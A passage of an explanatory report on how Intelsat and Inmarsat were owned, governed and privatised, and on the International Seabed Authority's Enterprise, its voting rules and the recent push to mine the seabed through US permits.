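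In Geneva that June, Soviet officials objected to the American plan for a majority based on telephone traffic, which took little account of television. The Americans replied that the country that pioneered the technology would inevitably have the main influence at first. The Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and in 1971 launched a rival organisation, Intersputnik, which remained small.

### Paying in and getting paid back

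The governments signed interim agreements on 20 August 1964 (UK Foreign Office, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System*, 1966). Each member, or a telephone company or agency it chose, took a quota that set its share of the costs and its votes. The estimated cost was $200 million, so Japan had to pay $4 million for its 2 percent quota, and COMSAT had to pay $122 million for its 61 percent.

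Members also paid for the capacity they used. A committee of the larger investors set a charge that would cover running costs, repay the capital over time and give investors a return on it. Suppose the charges came to $40 million in one year, of which $10 million covered running costs and $30 million went to the investors. A country with 2 percent of the quotas and 5 percent of the traffic would pay $2 million and receive $600,000. If it had 1 percent of the traffic, it would pay $400,000 and still receive $600,000, though part of that would be repayment of its own capital.

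Quotas were based on estimates of future international telephone traffic, which favoured the United States. Forethought adds that the formula also counted long-distance domestic calls, so American calls to Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico raised the US share further.

The committee decided which earth stations could connect and allotted capacity to each. It was supposed to meet every request as far as feasible, with some regard to quotas. COMSAT prepared the budgets, recommended the type of satellite, chose the contractors and operated the system, but it needed the committee's approval for any contract above $500,000.

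COMSAT both recommended contracts and, as the American investor, cast 61 percent of the votes on them. Under the agreements, it was to spread work among the members' industries in rough proportion to their quotas, but only where bids were comparable in quality, price and delivery. Pelton (2025) names Boeing, Lockheed and Hughes among the American aerospace companies that COMSAT and Intelsat could call on, and few European firms could match them in the 1960s.

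### Who could block the United States

Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1 percent and its guaranteed minimum at 50.5 percent. The printed annex to the agreement gives an initial share of 61.0 percent, and the quotas add up to 100 percent only with that figure. The original members had to reduce their quotas proportionally to give newcomers up to 17 percent in total. A share of 61.0 percent would therefore have remained a majority, falling no lower than 50.6 percent, while a share of 60.1 percent could have fallen to 49.9 percent.

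The other members held 39 percentage points. European countries had 30.5 of these, including 8.4 for Britain and 6.1 each for France and West Germany. Canada had 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.

Routine matters needed only a simple majority, so COMSAT could decide them alone when a quorum was present. Fourteen important matters required the largest member's votes plus 12.5 points. For some of these, the extra margin fell to 8.5 points if the committee had not decided within 60 days.

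| Matter | Points needed beyond the American 61 | How long a united Europe could block it |
|---|---|---|
| Routine business | None | Not at all |
| Type of satellite for the first global system; budgets, contracts and launches for the early programme | 12.5, then 8.5 after 60 days | 60 days |
| Charges, earth-station standards, extra contributions, COMSAT's fee as manager, later satellites | 12.5 | Until the interim agreements ended |

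Europe could use this power only if it stayed almost completely united. If Canada, Australia and Japan sided with the United States, their 8.5 points left it only 4 short. Britain, France or West Germany could each supply those 4 points by changing sides, and so could Italy and Switzerland together.

After 60 days the United States could approve decisions on the early programme without any European votes, but only if all three of the other allies agreed. Japan, with 2 percent, could therefore have joined Europe in blocking a launch contract indefinitely. American negotiators had insisted on including these three countries as a counterweight to the Europeans.

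Newcomers weakened Europe's position further. If they took their full 17 percent, the United States would have 50.6 percent, Europe 25.3, and Canada, Australia and Japan 7.1 between them. The newcomers and those three allies would hold 24.1 points, nearly twice what the United States needed from other members on even the most important matters, so Europe could no longer block anything without help. The United States' position would also weaken, because its three allies could no longer supply 8.5 points by themselves.

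The United States had an effective veto throughout, since the other members combined could never reach the required total. But Forethought reports that the committee took most decisions unanimously. The rules probably still affected those decisions, since members who knew how a vote would end had less reason to force one. Intelsat also moved quickly. Its first satellite went up in April 1965, and by 1969 Intelsat had global coverage, in time to broadcast the moon landing.

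### The settlement of 1973

The promised negotiations opened in Washington in February 1969 and took more than two years. The permanent treaty, the *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organisation (INTELSAT)* (1971), came into force in February 1973. Intelsat itself now owned the satellites, which the members had previously owned jointly, and each member's investment share was now based on its actual use of the system.

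No member of the new Board of Governors could cast more than 40 percent of the votes, however much it used the satellites. If American use had entitled COMSAT to 52 percent of the votes on a board of 21, the other twenty governors would have split the extra 12 percentage points equally, gaining 0.6 points each.

Article IX, which the Japanese space agency JAXA reproduces, allowed the Board to pass an important decision if at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes approved it, or if all but three governors did, however many votes they held. A member with 40 percent of the votes could by itself block the first route but not the second, so the United States needed three other governors on its side to block a decision. By the mid-1980s, COMSAT's share had fallen to 24 percent as other countries' traffic grew, according to Goodale's *The New Cable-TV Act*.

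The treaty also created an Assembly of Parties in which each government had one vote. The Office of Telecommunications Management's *INTELSAT Conference* (1968), a White House memo, had warned that an assembly with votes unrelated to use might make decisions that hurt the biggest users, "particularly the United States". The Assembly ended up with limited powers over the business, but it had a role in one important matter, approving separate satellite systems.

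COMSAT lost its position as manager more slowly. It stayed on under contract for six more years, until early 1979, while Intelsat built up its own staff under a Director General.

### Rockets held the monopoly together

The members generally understood the 1964 agreement to rule out regional systems, but it stated the aim of a single global system only in its preamble and set no penalty for building another. In practice the United States protected the monopoly by deciding whose satellites it would launch. *National Security Action Memorandum No. 338 (Revised)* (Rostow, 1967) allowed American agencies to refuse rockets, satellite parts and engineering drawings to any country that would use them to undercut the global system.

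The 1968 White House memo recommended refusing to launch satellites even for Canada, which wanted them to serve its own territory. If the United States agreed, the memo warned, France might demand a launch for Symphonie, a satellite it was building with West Germany, and refusing France would look as if the Americans and Canadians had rigged the rules. According to the memo, France also wanted to break Intelsat into regional systems, with the United States dominant in the Americas, France in Europe and Africa, and the Soviet Union in Asia.

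Article XIV of the 1971 treaty, printed in the United Nations Treaty Series, replaced the implied ban with a review process. A member that wanted its own international system had to consult the Assembly, which had six months to make a non-binding recommendation. The Assembly was to consider whether the new satellites would interfere with Intelsat's or cause Intelsat "significant economic harm". For domestic systems the Board looked only at technical compatibility, and military systems were exempt.

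Intelsat's verdicts could not legally stop anyone, but the United States could make them matter through its control of launches. It wanted European governments to help pay for its post-Apollo space programme and to give up developing their own large rocket, so it offered to launch their satellites. For commercial systems, the offer depended on Intelsat's verdict. *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, sent to COMSAT's president in January 1971, said that the United States would promise a launch only if two-thirds of the Assembly approved the system. Johnson saw "only the remotest possibility" of such a majority if the United States objected that the system would harm Intelsat. An American objection would therefore work as a veto as long as Europe had no large rocket of its own.

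NASA launched the two Symphonie satellites in December 1974 and August 1975. Inventing Europe's *The unfinished Symphonie* explains that the contract allowed only experimental and humanitarian use, which ended the hope of competing with Intelsat. The episode strengthened the case for Ariane, the European rocket that first flew in 1979. Once European governments could launch their own satellites, they could disregard a negative recommendation from the Assembly.

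### Rivals and cables

Countries with large territories were the first to build separate systems. Canada launched a domestic satellite on an American rocket in 1972. That year the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), the US telecommunications regulator, opened the American domestic market to private satellites under its "Open Skies" policy (discussed in a chapter of a study for the Government of Canada, 1983). Regional systems followed, including Eutelsat in Europe, Arabsat in the Middle East and Indonesia's Palapa. Each went through Intelsat's consultation procedure, which the members never used to stop a determined group of countries from building its own system.

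Private American companies applied in 1983 to compete with Intelsat on international routes. After more than a year of government debate, Reagan (1984) determined that separate systems were "required in the national interest". The FCC approved the first ones in 1985, on condition that they did not connect to the public telephone network. According to its order (also reproduced by JAXA), this would protect Intelsat's core revenue while allowing competition for private business networks. The US Code (2011) also required at least one foreign authority to approve each system.

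Intelsat needed some protection from competition because it had to charge every customer the same rate for the same type of service. Suppose a call costs 1 to carry on a busy route and 5 on a quiet one, and nine calls in ten are on the busy route. A uniform price of 1.4 covers the total cost. If a rival then offers the busy route at 1.2, Intelsat can either keep its price and lose most of its customers there, or cut its price to 1.2 on every route and lose money. The uniform price benefited poor countries with little traffic at the expense of customers on busy routes.

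PanAmSat, which the broadcasting executive René Anselmo founded in 1984, was the first private company to use the opening. It found its foreign partner in Peru and launched its first satellite in 1988 on a European Ariane rocket. In 1989 it sued COMSAT for trying to shut it out of the market. An American appeals court held that COMSAT was immune from antitrust claims over what it did as an Intelsat member, but not over what it did as an ordinary carrier. A competitor that believed Intelsat was abusing its monopoly therefore had fewer remedies than the Italian steelmaker Meroni had against the High Authority.

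Cables hurt Intelsat more than PanAmSat did. The first transatlantic optical fibre cable opened in December 1988 and could carry about 40,000 telephone calls at once, far more than earlier copper cables. During the 1990s Intelsat lost most of its telephone traffic between well-connected countries and turned to television, private networks and places that cables did not reach. The FCC also relaxed the ban on connecting private satellites to the public network.

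### Inmarsat and safety at sea

Ships far from land used to depend on shortwave radio, which often failed when conditions in the upper atmosphere changed, so a ship in trouble might not be able to reach anyone. Intelsat had not been designed for antennas on moving decks. In 1973, eight member states of Europe's joint space organisation, together with Norway, backed a maritime satellite project called Marots, according to the European Space Agency's history. Meanwhile, the United Nations' shipping agency, now called the International Maritime Organization, convened a conference to set up a global system.

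The result was the International Maritime Satellite Organization, or Inmarsat, whose founding convention came into force in July 1979. It copied much of Intelsat's design. Members invested through their telephone companies or agencies, held shares based on their use of the system, and received a return on their investment. But the Soviet Union joined at the start as one of the largest investors, and no member could cast more than 25 percent of the votes in Inmarsat's council. Inmarsat also had less to build at first because it leased its satellites, including an improved version of Marots. It began service in 1982 and owned no satellites until 1990.

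Soviet diplomats had objected in 1964 to an American majority in Intelsat, and Inmarsat did not have one. Both superpowers also wanted safety at sea, which had little propaganda value for either, and by the late 1970s the United States no longer had a large lead that it wanted to exploit. This one case can't separate these causes, but it shows that a Cold War rival would invest in a jointly owned system on some terms.

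From 1992 to February 1999, governments phased in the Global Maritime Distress and Safety System, which requires passenger ships and larger cargo ships on international voyages to carry equipment for automatic distress calls. Inmarsat's satellites carried these calls over most of the world's oceans. By then Inmarsat also served aircraft and lorries, and companies such as Iridium were building satellite networks for handheld phones. Inmarsat's members feared that a treaty organisation could not raise money or take decisions fast enough to compete. On 15 April 1999 they transferred the satellites and the business to a private company in London and received shares in it.

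### Privatising Intelsat

Intelsat took longer to privatise, partly because its competitors objected to its advantages. It paid no national income taxes and had legal immunity, and many of its owners were national telephone monopolies that could refuse rival satellites access to their markets. In 1998 the members moved several satellites to a new private company, New Skies, but most of Intelsat stayed as it was. In October 1999 the Assembly agreed in principle to privatise the rest.

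The US Congress could not dissolve Intelsat, an international organisation, but it could set terms for access to the American market, Intelsat's largest. The Open-market Reorganization for the Betterment of International Telecommunications Act (ORBIT Act), which became law in March 2000, required the FCC to restrict that access for many services if Intelsat did not become an independent commercial company by a deadline in 2001. The former members also had to dilute their ownership later by selling shares to outsiders.

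Intelsat transferred its satellites to a company in Bermuda on 18 July 2001. The members became shareholders in proportion to their investment shares, much as partners do when they incorporate a firm, and most sold their shares within a few years. Euratom, by contrast, received nothing for its plutonium when Britain left, because its title to the plutonium had no commercial value.

### What stayed public

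The treaties remained in force after the businesses were sold. The International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO) kept a small staff in Washington to supervise the new Intelsat's public obligations. The company had to maintain global coverage and serve countries without discrimination. Poor countries and those that depended heavily on its satellites could obtain contracts that protected their capacity and prices for years after the sale. These contracts partly replaced the help those countries had received from uniform pricing.

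The International Mobile Satellite Organization (IMSO), based in London, does similar work for distress services at sea. It was set up to oversee Inmarsat, but it now also oversees Iridium, which was recognised as a provider in 2018. IMSO's members kept the part of the work that a private owner might neglect, and they could apply the same rules to a competitor.

Neither body owns or operates satellites, or allocates capacity. Both rely on contracts with the companies, and have to enforce those contracts through arbitration or through governments that license the satellites. The arrangement works best when the public service costs the company little. A distress call uses very little capacity, and a company that failed to carry one would cause a scandal as well as breach its contract. Protecting a poor country's connection can cost more, and a company in financial difficulty has more reason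 to cut spending on it.

Private equity firms bought Intelsat in 2005, and in 2006 it bought PanAmSat, the rival that had attacked it for years. Intelsat went bankrupt in 2020 with about $15 billion of debt, largely from these and later buyouts, and came out in 2022 owing about half as much. The Luxembourg satellite company SES bought it for $3.1 billion in July 2025. Inmarsat was sold to private equity firms in 2003 and traded on the London stock exchange from 2005 until another group of investors took it private in 2019. The American company Viasat bought it in May 2023. In 2026 SES and Viasat both faced strong competition from Starlink, the network of thousands of satellites owned by Elon Musk's SpaceX.

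### Mission accomplished, or an owner who lost interest?

One reading of this history is that the monopoly achieved its purpose and then ended in an unusually orderly way. Private companies in the 1960s would probably have served the profitable Atlantic routes first. Intelsat connected most of the world within about a decade, and by the 1990s the satellite industry had enough competitors to bring prices down. The members shared the proceeds and left oversight bodies in place for services that the market might neglect.

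According to the other reading, the United States built the monopoly for its own purposes and dismantled it when those purposes changed. When it served their foreign policy, American officials protected Intelsat by withholding rockets, and they later used access to the American market to force its sale. Forethought gives weight to the end of the Cold War, which made it less important to win over poor countries with satellite links. But Reagan approved separate satellite systems in 1984, when relations with Moscow were bad and fibre-optic cables had not yet crossed the Atlantic. His administration's commitment to competition at home, where the government had just broken up AT&T, probably explains the timing better than the end of the Cold War does.

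American policy was only one cause of these changes. European governments had wanted regional satellites since the 1960s, and fibre would have taken the telephone traffic whatever the United States did. Inmarsat's members privatised it before the ORBIT Act was passed, although American officials had been urging reform there too. The United States decided when Intelsat's protection would end and on what terms, but by 2001 preserving the old organisation would have been expensive for anyone.

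Poor countries had the most to lose, and they had the votes to block an amendment to the treaty. An amendment needed two-thirds of the votes in the Assembly, where each government had one vote, and poor countries made up well over a third of the membership. But a veto could not have kept traffic on the busy routes with Intelsat, which used the revenue to support the quiet routes, or made Congress admit Intelsat to the American market, so poor countries bargained for protected contracts instead.

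## Ownership on behalf of mankind: the International Seabed Authority and its Enterprise

The governments that designed the International Seabed Authority, a treaty body in Kingston, Jamaica, wanted all of mankind to own the minerals of the deep seabed beyond any country's jurisdiction, an area that covers most of the ocean floor. Unlike Intelsat, which belonged to its investors, the minerals were also meant to belong to people whose countries had invested nothing.

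Most would-be miners want polymetallic nodules, potato-sized lumps that lie on seabed plains 3 to 6.5 kilometres down and contain manganese, nickel, copper and cobalt. A ship would lower a vehicle to collect the nodules and pump them up a pipe. As of October 2026 nobody was doing this commercially, according to the Geneva Environment Network's *Deep-Sea Mining Governance and the Role of Geneva*.

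### Common heritage

In 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, warned that countries with the right technology would divide the ocean floor among themselves, and proposed treating it as the common heritage of mankind. The General Assembly adopted the principle in December 1970 with no votes against, and the United States voted in favour.

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) made the principle binding on the states that joined. They may not claim sovereignty over any part of the deep seabed or recognise anyone else's claim. Mankind as a whole holds all rights in the minerals, and the Authority acts on its behalf. Nobody can sell the minerals where they lie, but a miner who brings them up under a contract with the Authority owns them. Euratom, by contrast, becomes the owner of enriched uranium when someone produces it.

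Under the Convention, only the Authority can license mining, and it must share the revenue fairly, giving particular consideration to poor countries. It can inspect mining equipment at sea, but it has no custody of the nodules, which are unguarded against unlicensed ships, though very hard to reach.

### One cuts, the other chooses

Developing countries wanted the Authority to do the mining itself, through an operating company, the Enterprise, that would also process and sell the metals. Industrial countries wanted it to license other companies. The Convention allows both, in what diplomats called the parallel system:

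1. A company with a government sponsor explores an area large enough for two mines.
2. It divides the area into two parts of equal estimated commercial value and gives the Authority all its data on both, including maps, samples and metal content.
3. The Authority normally has 45 days to choose the part it will reserve.
4. Once the Authority approves the company's plan and signs a contract, the company can work the other part.
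5. The Enterprise decides whether to mine the reserved part, alone or with a partner. If it declines, a developing country, or a company that one sponsors, may apply.

A company that divides an area worth 100 into parts worth 70 and 30 will probably end up with the 30, so it does better to divide evenly. It could still cheat by making the poorer part look richer, for example by withholding its best samples from the other part, so the Convention requires it to hand over all its data on both.

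The last step has mattered most in practice. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm, holds its Pacific exploration sites in reserved areas through subsidiaries that Nauru and Tonga sponsored.

### Help for the Enterprise

The Enterprise could make little use of a reserved site without money, ships or know-how, so the Convention obliged member states to finance its first mine and private miners to sell it their technology.

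Every mining contract was to require the company to make its seabed technology available to the Enterprise on fair commercial terms, but only if the Enterprise could not buy equally good equipment on the open market. If another firm owned the technology, the miner had to get that firm's written agreement to supply the Enterprise too, or stop using the technology. Arbitrators could settle disputes over price. These duties would end ten years after the Enterprise began commercial production. The Enterprise would have had to pay for the technology, but a manufacturer with valuable secrets might well have preferred not to supply seabed miners at all.

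The Convention also limited how much nickel anyone could take from the seabed, to protect countries with mines on land, especially developing ones, from a fall in prices. The ceiling depended on growth in world demand. Suppose the world uses 600,000 tonnes of nickel a year and demand grows by 4 percent annually. Over the five years before seabed mining starts, demand rises by about 130,000 tonnes, and the Authority could license seabed production equal to the whole increase. After that, it could add only 60 percent of further growth. By the fifth year of mining, demand has risen by about another 158,000 tonnes, which brings the ceiling to about 225,000. The Enterprise had first claim on 38,000 tonnes, and no single mine could produce more than 46,500, so there would be just enough room for four full-size private mines.

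### The American refusal

President Reagan ordered a review of the draft treaty in 1981. In January 1982 he said he would support a treaty if negotiators changed the mining provisions, partly to prevent the Authority's operating arm from monopolising the minerals (Reagan Library, 1982). The changes he got did not satisfy him. On 30 April the conference adopted the Convention by 130 votes to 4, with 17 abstentions. The United States, Israel, Turkey and Venezuela voted against. In July Reagan announced that he would not sign, and pointed out that the countries voting no or abstaining produced more than 60 percent of the world's gross national product (Reagan Library, 1982).

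Reagan's complaint about the Enterprise was reasonable. A private firm would have to explore two sites to get one, pay $500,000 to apply and $1 million a year afterwards, and then compete with the Enterprise, which the firm's own government had helped to finance. It might also have to sell the Enterprise its equipment. Even with an approved plan, the firm could not start mining if the ceiling on nickel production left no room, so Reagan objected that future miners had no assured access.

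Companies already exploring the seabed had less to fear. Multinational Monitor (1982), an American magazine critical of big business, reported that the negotiators had given guarantees to six existing mining consortia, including one led by the American company Kennecott.

Reagan also objected that other countries could amend the treaty and bind the United States without its consent. Fifteen years after commercial mining began, members were to hold a conference to review the system. If they could not agree within five years, three-quarters of them could adopt amendments, which would bind every member, including those that had voted against them, once three-quarters had ratified them. The amendments would not affect existing contracts.

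How much these objections explain Reagan's refusal to sign is disputed. Tommy Koh, the Singaporean diplomat who presided over the conference, thought that ideological conservatives, who disliked the UN itself, had defeated pragmatic ones inside the administration. Reagan's diary partly supports this view. On 29 June 1982, he wrote that he would not sign "even without seabed mining provisions". The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposes the treaty, cites the entry in *Why Reagan Would Still Reject the Law of the Sea Treaty* as proof that repairing those provisions could never have satisfied him. That is probably right about Reagan, but several later presidents of both parties supported joining.

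### A different idea of ownership

Two years before the vote, the U.S. Congress had passed its own law, the *Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act* (1980). It treats seabed mining as a freedom of the high seas, like fishing. A fish in the open ocean belongs to nobody until someone catches it. Likewise, Congress disclaimed American ownership of the seabed but gave permit holders the right to own and sell the nodules they recovered.

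A country that doesn't own a site has trouble keeping others off it. An American licence excludes only other Americans and the nationals of "reciprocating states", countries whose licences the United States recognises in return. Licences were therefore worth more when more governments recognised each other's. West Germany, Britain, France and Japan passed similar laws between 1980 and 1982, and in 1984 eight industrial countries agreed not to license overlapping claims.

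Congress meant the Deep Seabed Hard Mineral Resources Act of 1980 as a stopgap until the United States joined a treaty. Congress accepted the principle that the deep seabed is the common heritage of mankind, but expected a treaty to define it. The Act also barred commercial mining before 1988 and planned a fund to share revenue with other countries. The United States has never joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, so the Act is still in force, and The Metals Company has applied for American permits under it.

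### The 1994 Agreement

The Convention needed 60 ratifications, and by July 1994 it had 61. All but one came from developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994). The Authority was due to open that November without most of the countries that had the money and technology to mine.

The UN Secretary-General had been holding informal talks since 1990 to prevent this. On 28 July 1994 governments adopted the United Nations' *1994 Agreement Relating to the Implementation of Part XI*. Part XI is the Convention's seabed chapter, and the Agreement overrides it wherever the two conflict.

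| Subject | 1982 Convention | 1994 Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| The Enterprise's money | Members finance its first mine | Members need not finance any mine |
| The Enterprise's first operations | Alone or with partners | Joint ventures only |
| Technology | Forced sale on fair terms | Bought on the open market or obtained through partners |
| Production | Nickel ceiling, with a share for the Enterprise | No ceiling, but limits on subsidies |
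| Changing the system | Three-quarters of members could bind the rest after a review | The Council must first agree by consensus |
| Reserved sites | One for every site a company receives | Kept, but the company that found the site gets the first offer of a joint venture |

The Agreement also guaranteed a seat on the Authority's governing Council to the state with the largest economy on the day the Convention entered into force, which was the United States. The concessions brought in most other industrial countries, and the Authority now has 171 member states plus the European Union. The United States has not taken its seat, although its objections did most to shape the new terms, because the Senate has never voted on the Agreement that President Clinton signed.

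Developing countries gave up most of the provisions that would have made the Enterprise a real competitor. They kept the common heritage principle and the reserved sites, and the Authority gained members who could pay its bills.

### A mining company with two staff

The Enterprise has never mined anything. Since 1994 it has existed only as a set of duties inside the Authority's secretariat. The Council created the post of interim director general in a decision published in April 2023 (International Seabed Authority, 2023). In May 2026 the Enterprise had two staff, the interim director general and a research assistant (International Seabed Authority, *Report on activities related to the Enterprise*, 2026).

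They go to metals conferences, comment on draft rules and look for a partner. The partner would supply the capital and technology, and the Enterprise would mainly contribute reserved sites. The interim director general reported "very encouraging" talks with one company, but there was no agreement yet.

The Enterprise can become independent once another operator's commercial mine is approved, or once somebody applies for a joint venture with it and the Council finds that joint ventures follow "sound commercial principles", which neither treaty defines. Some potential partners say they are reluctant to commit until there are mining rules, so the Enterprise has to wait for rules it has no vote on.

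Others also want the Enterprise's sites. In September 2025 the company Impossible Metals Bahrain applied to explore a reserved area. The interim director general did not object, which is understandable because the Enterprise could not have explored the area itself. But each site it passes up leaves it with less to offer a partner. Applications made outside the treaty also overlap about 80,000 square kilometres of reserved seabed, an area nearly the size of Austria.

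The loss of its funding in 1994 cannot fully explain why the Enterprise never opened a mine. Reagan had admitted in 1982 that metal markets did not justify seabed mining, and no private company has started commercial production since. A well-financed Enterprise might have opened a mine anyway, but its members would probably have lost money.

### How few members can stop the Council

The Council has 36 members and takes most of the Authority's important decisions. Four members represent large consumers or importers of the minerals, four represent the biggest investors in seabed mining, and four represent major exporters of the same metals mined on land. Each group forms a "chamber", and most of the developing countries on the Council form a fourth, larger one.

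Members first try to reach consensus. If they cannot, an ordinary decision of substance needs two-thirds of the votes, and a majority of any chamber can block it. Three of the four investor countries can therefore defeat a proposal that the other 33 members support.

Mining plans follow a different rule. The Legal and Technical Commission, an expert panel elected by the Council, reviews each plan first. If it recommends approval, the Council must approve the plan unless two-thirds of those voting, including a majority in every chamber, vote to refuse. If 34 members vote to refuse and two investor countries vote against refusal, the plan passes because the investor chamber is split two to two. If the Council makes no decision, the plan normally passes after 60 days.

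| Decision | Fewest members that can stop it, if all 36 vote |
|---|---|
| Ordinary decision of substance | 3, in a chamber of four |
| Approving a mining plan without the Commission's recommendation | 3, in a chamber of four |
| Refusing a mining plan that the Commission recommends | 2, in a chamber of four |
| Adopting mining rules | 1 |

In a June 2023 briefing, Pew Charitable Trusts (2023), an American non-profit that works on ocean conservation, treated abstentions as enough to save a recommended plan. But the usual UN practice is not to count members who abstain as voting, so two abstentions might not be enough.

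The Commission decides by simple majority. With its original 15 members, eight experts and two governments could in principle have got a mine approved even if every other Council member objected. The 1982 version protected applicants even more. The Council could refuse a plan only by consensus, not counting the applicant's sponsors, so one other friendly government could save it.

The 1994 negotiators kept refusal difficult to protect applicants whom the Commission had found qualified under the Authority's rules, according to the record of the talks quoted by Pew. A company that had spent years exploring a site and met every published condition would not lose it because a majority of governments disliked its sponsor. The rule is a serious attempt to stop an owner from favouring some members, a problem that Lilienthal's consultants had barely discussed.

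It assumes that the rules exist, and the Convention requires consensus to adopt them, defined as the absence of any formal objection. If a member objects, a conciliation committee of up to nine members has 14 days to find a compromise, but nobody can override an objection that remains. Negotiators reserved consensus for the most sensitive questions, including mining rules, because these affect miners' profits, land producers' income and damage to the ocean floor. The Authority began work on its mining code in 2000 and has adopted rules for exploration. Rules for commercial mining were still under negotiation in August 2026, with talks due to continue into 2027, according to the Research Institute for Sustainability's *How to Govern the Deep Ocean?* (2026).

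### Deadlock on rules, approval of plans

A government opposed to seabed mining can therefore block the rules by itself, but this may not prevent the mining. Under the 1994 Agreement, the Council must consider a pending application even if it misses a two-year deadline for finishing the rules. If the Commission then recommended approval, the objecting government would need the votes of 23 others, and a majority in every chamber, to refuse the application. Blocking the rules would also have blocked the environmental standards in them.

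The Council tried to reduce this risk in March 2023 by deciding that commercial mining should not take place without rules, and it emphasised that the Commission need not recommend anything. Germany and the Netherlands wanted to go further and instruct the Commission not to recommend approval until there were rules. Some members, including China and Norway, objected that this would interfere with the Commission's independence. Pew replied that the Convention makes the Commission subordinate to the Council and bound by its directives.

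Pew is probably right about what the drafters intended, because experts cannot fairly apply criteria that nobody has agreed on. But the voting rule makes no exception for a period without rules, and an instruction to the Commission is itself a decision that three members of a small chamber could block. The Authority has not yet approved a commercial mine, so nobody knows whether the 2023 decision would hold.

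Exploration contracts are also easy to keep. Mongabay's *UN regulator delays deep sea mining rules but extends criticized exploration contract* (2026) reports that in July 2026 the Authority put off its mining rules again but extended a contested exploration contract. The 1994 Agreement requires an extension if a contractor has tried in good faith to complete its preparations but could not for reasons beyond its control, or if economic conditions don't yet justify mining. A contractor can plausibly cite the missing rules as a reason beyond its control, so each year of deadlock makes the next extension easier to justify.

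## Bypassing the monopoly: deep-sea mining since 2021

A mining company that doesn't want to keep waiting for the Authority's rules can turn to a government that never joined the Authority. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that explores the Pacific through subsidiaries in Nauru and Tonga, did this in 2025 after four years of trying to make the Authority move faster.

### The two-year rule

In June 2021 Lionel Aingimea, then president of Nauru, notified the Authority that Nauru Ocean Resources Inc. (NORI), a Nauruan subsidiary of The Metals Company, intended to apply for a mining contract. Nauru is an island state of about 12,000 people. The letter triggered a clause in the 1994 Agreement known as the two-year rule. Once a member invokes it on behalf of a company that intends to apply, the Council has two years to finish the rules for commercial mining. If the Council misses the deadline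 and an application is pending, it must "consider and provisionally approve" the application using the Convention, the Agreement and any draft rules it has provisionally adopted.

Delay had helped the opponents of mining, but after Nauru's letter it could help the applicant. Lawyers disagreed about whether the clause would force the Council to approve the application. Those who thought the Council could still refuse argued that there would be little point in considering an application that had to be approved.

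The deadline passed on 9 July 2023 without a mining code, but this had no immediate effect because NORI had not applied to mine. That month the Council set itself a new target of 2025, which it also missed.

Nauru's letter probably helped the opponents too, by giving them a date to organise around. Palau and Fiji launched an alliance for a moratorium in June 2022, and later that year France called for a complete ban. Mongabay reported that by July 2026, 45 countries wanted a moratorium or a precautionary pause. Any one of them with a seat on the Council can block the rules.

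The dispute also affected the choice of Secretary-General. Michael Lodge, a British lawyer who had held the post since 2017, sought a third term in 2024. His critics said he was too close to the mining companies, which he denied. On 2 August 2024 the members elected Leticia Carvalho, a Brazilian oceanographer, over him by 79 votes to 34. The Secretary-General has no vote on the mining code, so the change could not end the deadlock.

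### Washington opens another route

The Metals Company had planned to apply to the Authority in June 2025, with or without a mining code. In March 2025, while the Council was meeting in Kingston, the company announced that it would seek American permits under the 1980 act instead. On 24 April President Trump ordered federal agencies by executive order to speed up seabed mining. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Unleashes America's Offshore Critical Minerals and Resources* (2025), the policy covers the seabed "both within and beyond national jurisdiction" and is partly meant to counter China's influence over these minerals.

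Days later the company's American subsidiary, TMC USA, applied to the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The areas it wanted overlapped substantially with those NORI and its Tongan sister company already held under contracts with the Authority.

NOAA then shortened the process. Companies used to need an exploration licence before they could apply for a commercial permit, with a separate environmental study for each. Since January 2026 they can apply for both together. According to Greenberg Traurig's *NOAA finalizes changes to deep seabed mining regulations*, some commenters objected because data from exploration could inform the study for the commercial permit. NOAA replied that it could still require two studies where needed.

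TMC USA combined its applications for one of its two areas. NOAA declared in *Deep Seabed Mining* (2026), a notice published on 19 August, that the combined application met its information requirements. It gave the public 60 days to comment and held an online hearing on 13 October.

For the other area, about 122,000 square kilometres, the company wants only an exploration licence for now, and NOAA certified that application in May. In September, two conservation groups sued over NOAA's certification of an exploration application from TMC USA. They argue that NOAA broke the 1980 act by not letting the public see the relevant studies, according to the Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026).

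On 9 November The Metals Company said it expected NOAA to decide on the combined application by mid-December (Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026)). NOAA had not announced a decision by late November. It has never permitted commercial mining of the international seabed, and the only exploration licences it listed in July 2026 were two that Lockheed Martin has held since 1984.

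The United States also auctioned two seabed leases off American Samoa on 19 November. Seas At Risk's *US moves ahead with first deep-sea mining leases* (2026) criticises the sale but notes that the leases lie within American jurisdiction, so they do not bypass the Authority.

### Three questions for NORI

The Authority cannot stop an American agency from issuing permits, but it has contracts with two of The Metals Company's subsidiaries. On 21 July 2025 the Council ordered an inquiry into whether any contractors were breaking their obligations, including through indirect involvement in activities outside the treaty.

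In January 2026 the Secretary-General asked all 21 contractors for information, according to the court papers in *Case Concerning an Inquiry by the International Seabed Authority* (2026) at the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS), a court in Hamburg set up under the Convention. All 21 replied that nothing had put them at risk of a violation. NORI added that the inquiry was unlawful because the Convention gave the Secretary-General no power to supervise contractors.

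The Legal and Technical Commission was not satisfied. It singled out NORI and its Tongan sister, Tonga Offshore Mining Limited (TOML), and in March sent NORI three questions:

1. Had NORI done anything, directly or indirectly, that might help someone appropriate part of the international seabed outside the treaty, or did it plan to?
2. Had it done anything inconsistent with its exclusive rights under its contract, or did it plan to?
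3. Had it shared data from its exploration with anyone outside the contract, or would it?

NORI could probably give a reassuring answer to a narrower version of the first question, since TMC USA, not NORI, had applied to NOAA, and the law normally treats companies with the same parent as separate. The question about data is harder to avoid, because an applicant has to show what is on the seabed, and NORI and TOML had spent years surveying these areas under their contracts with the Authority. But the Commission would still have to find out what data had been transferred and whether the contracts forbade it.

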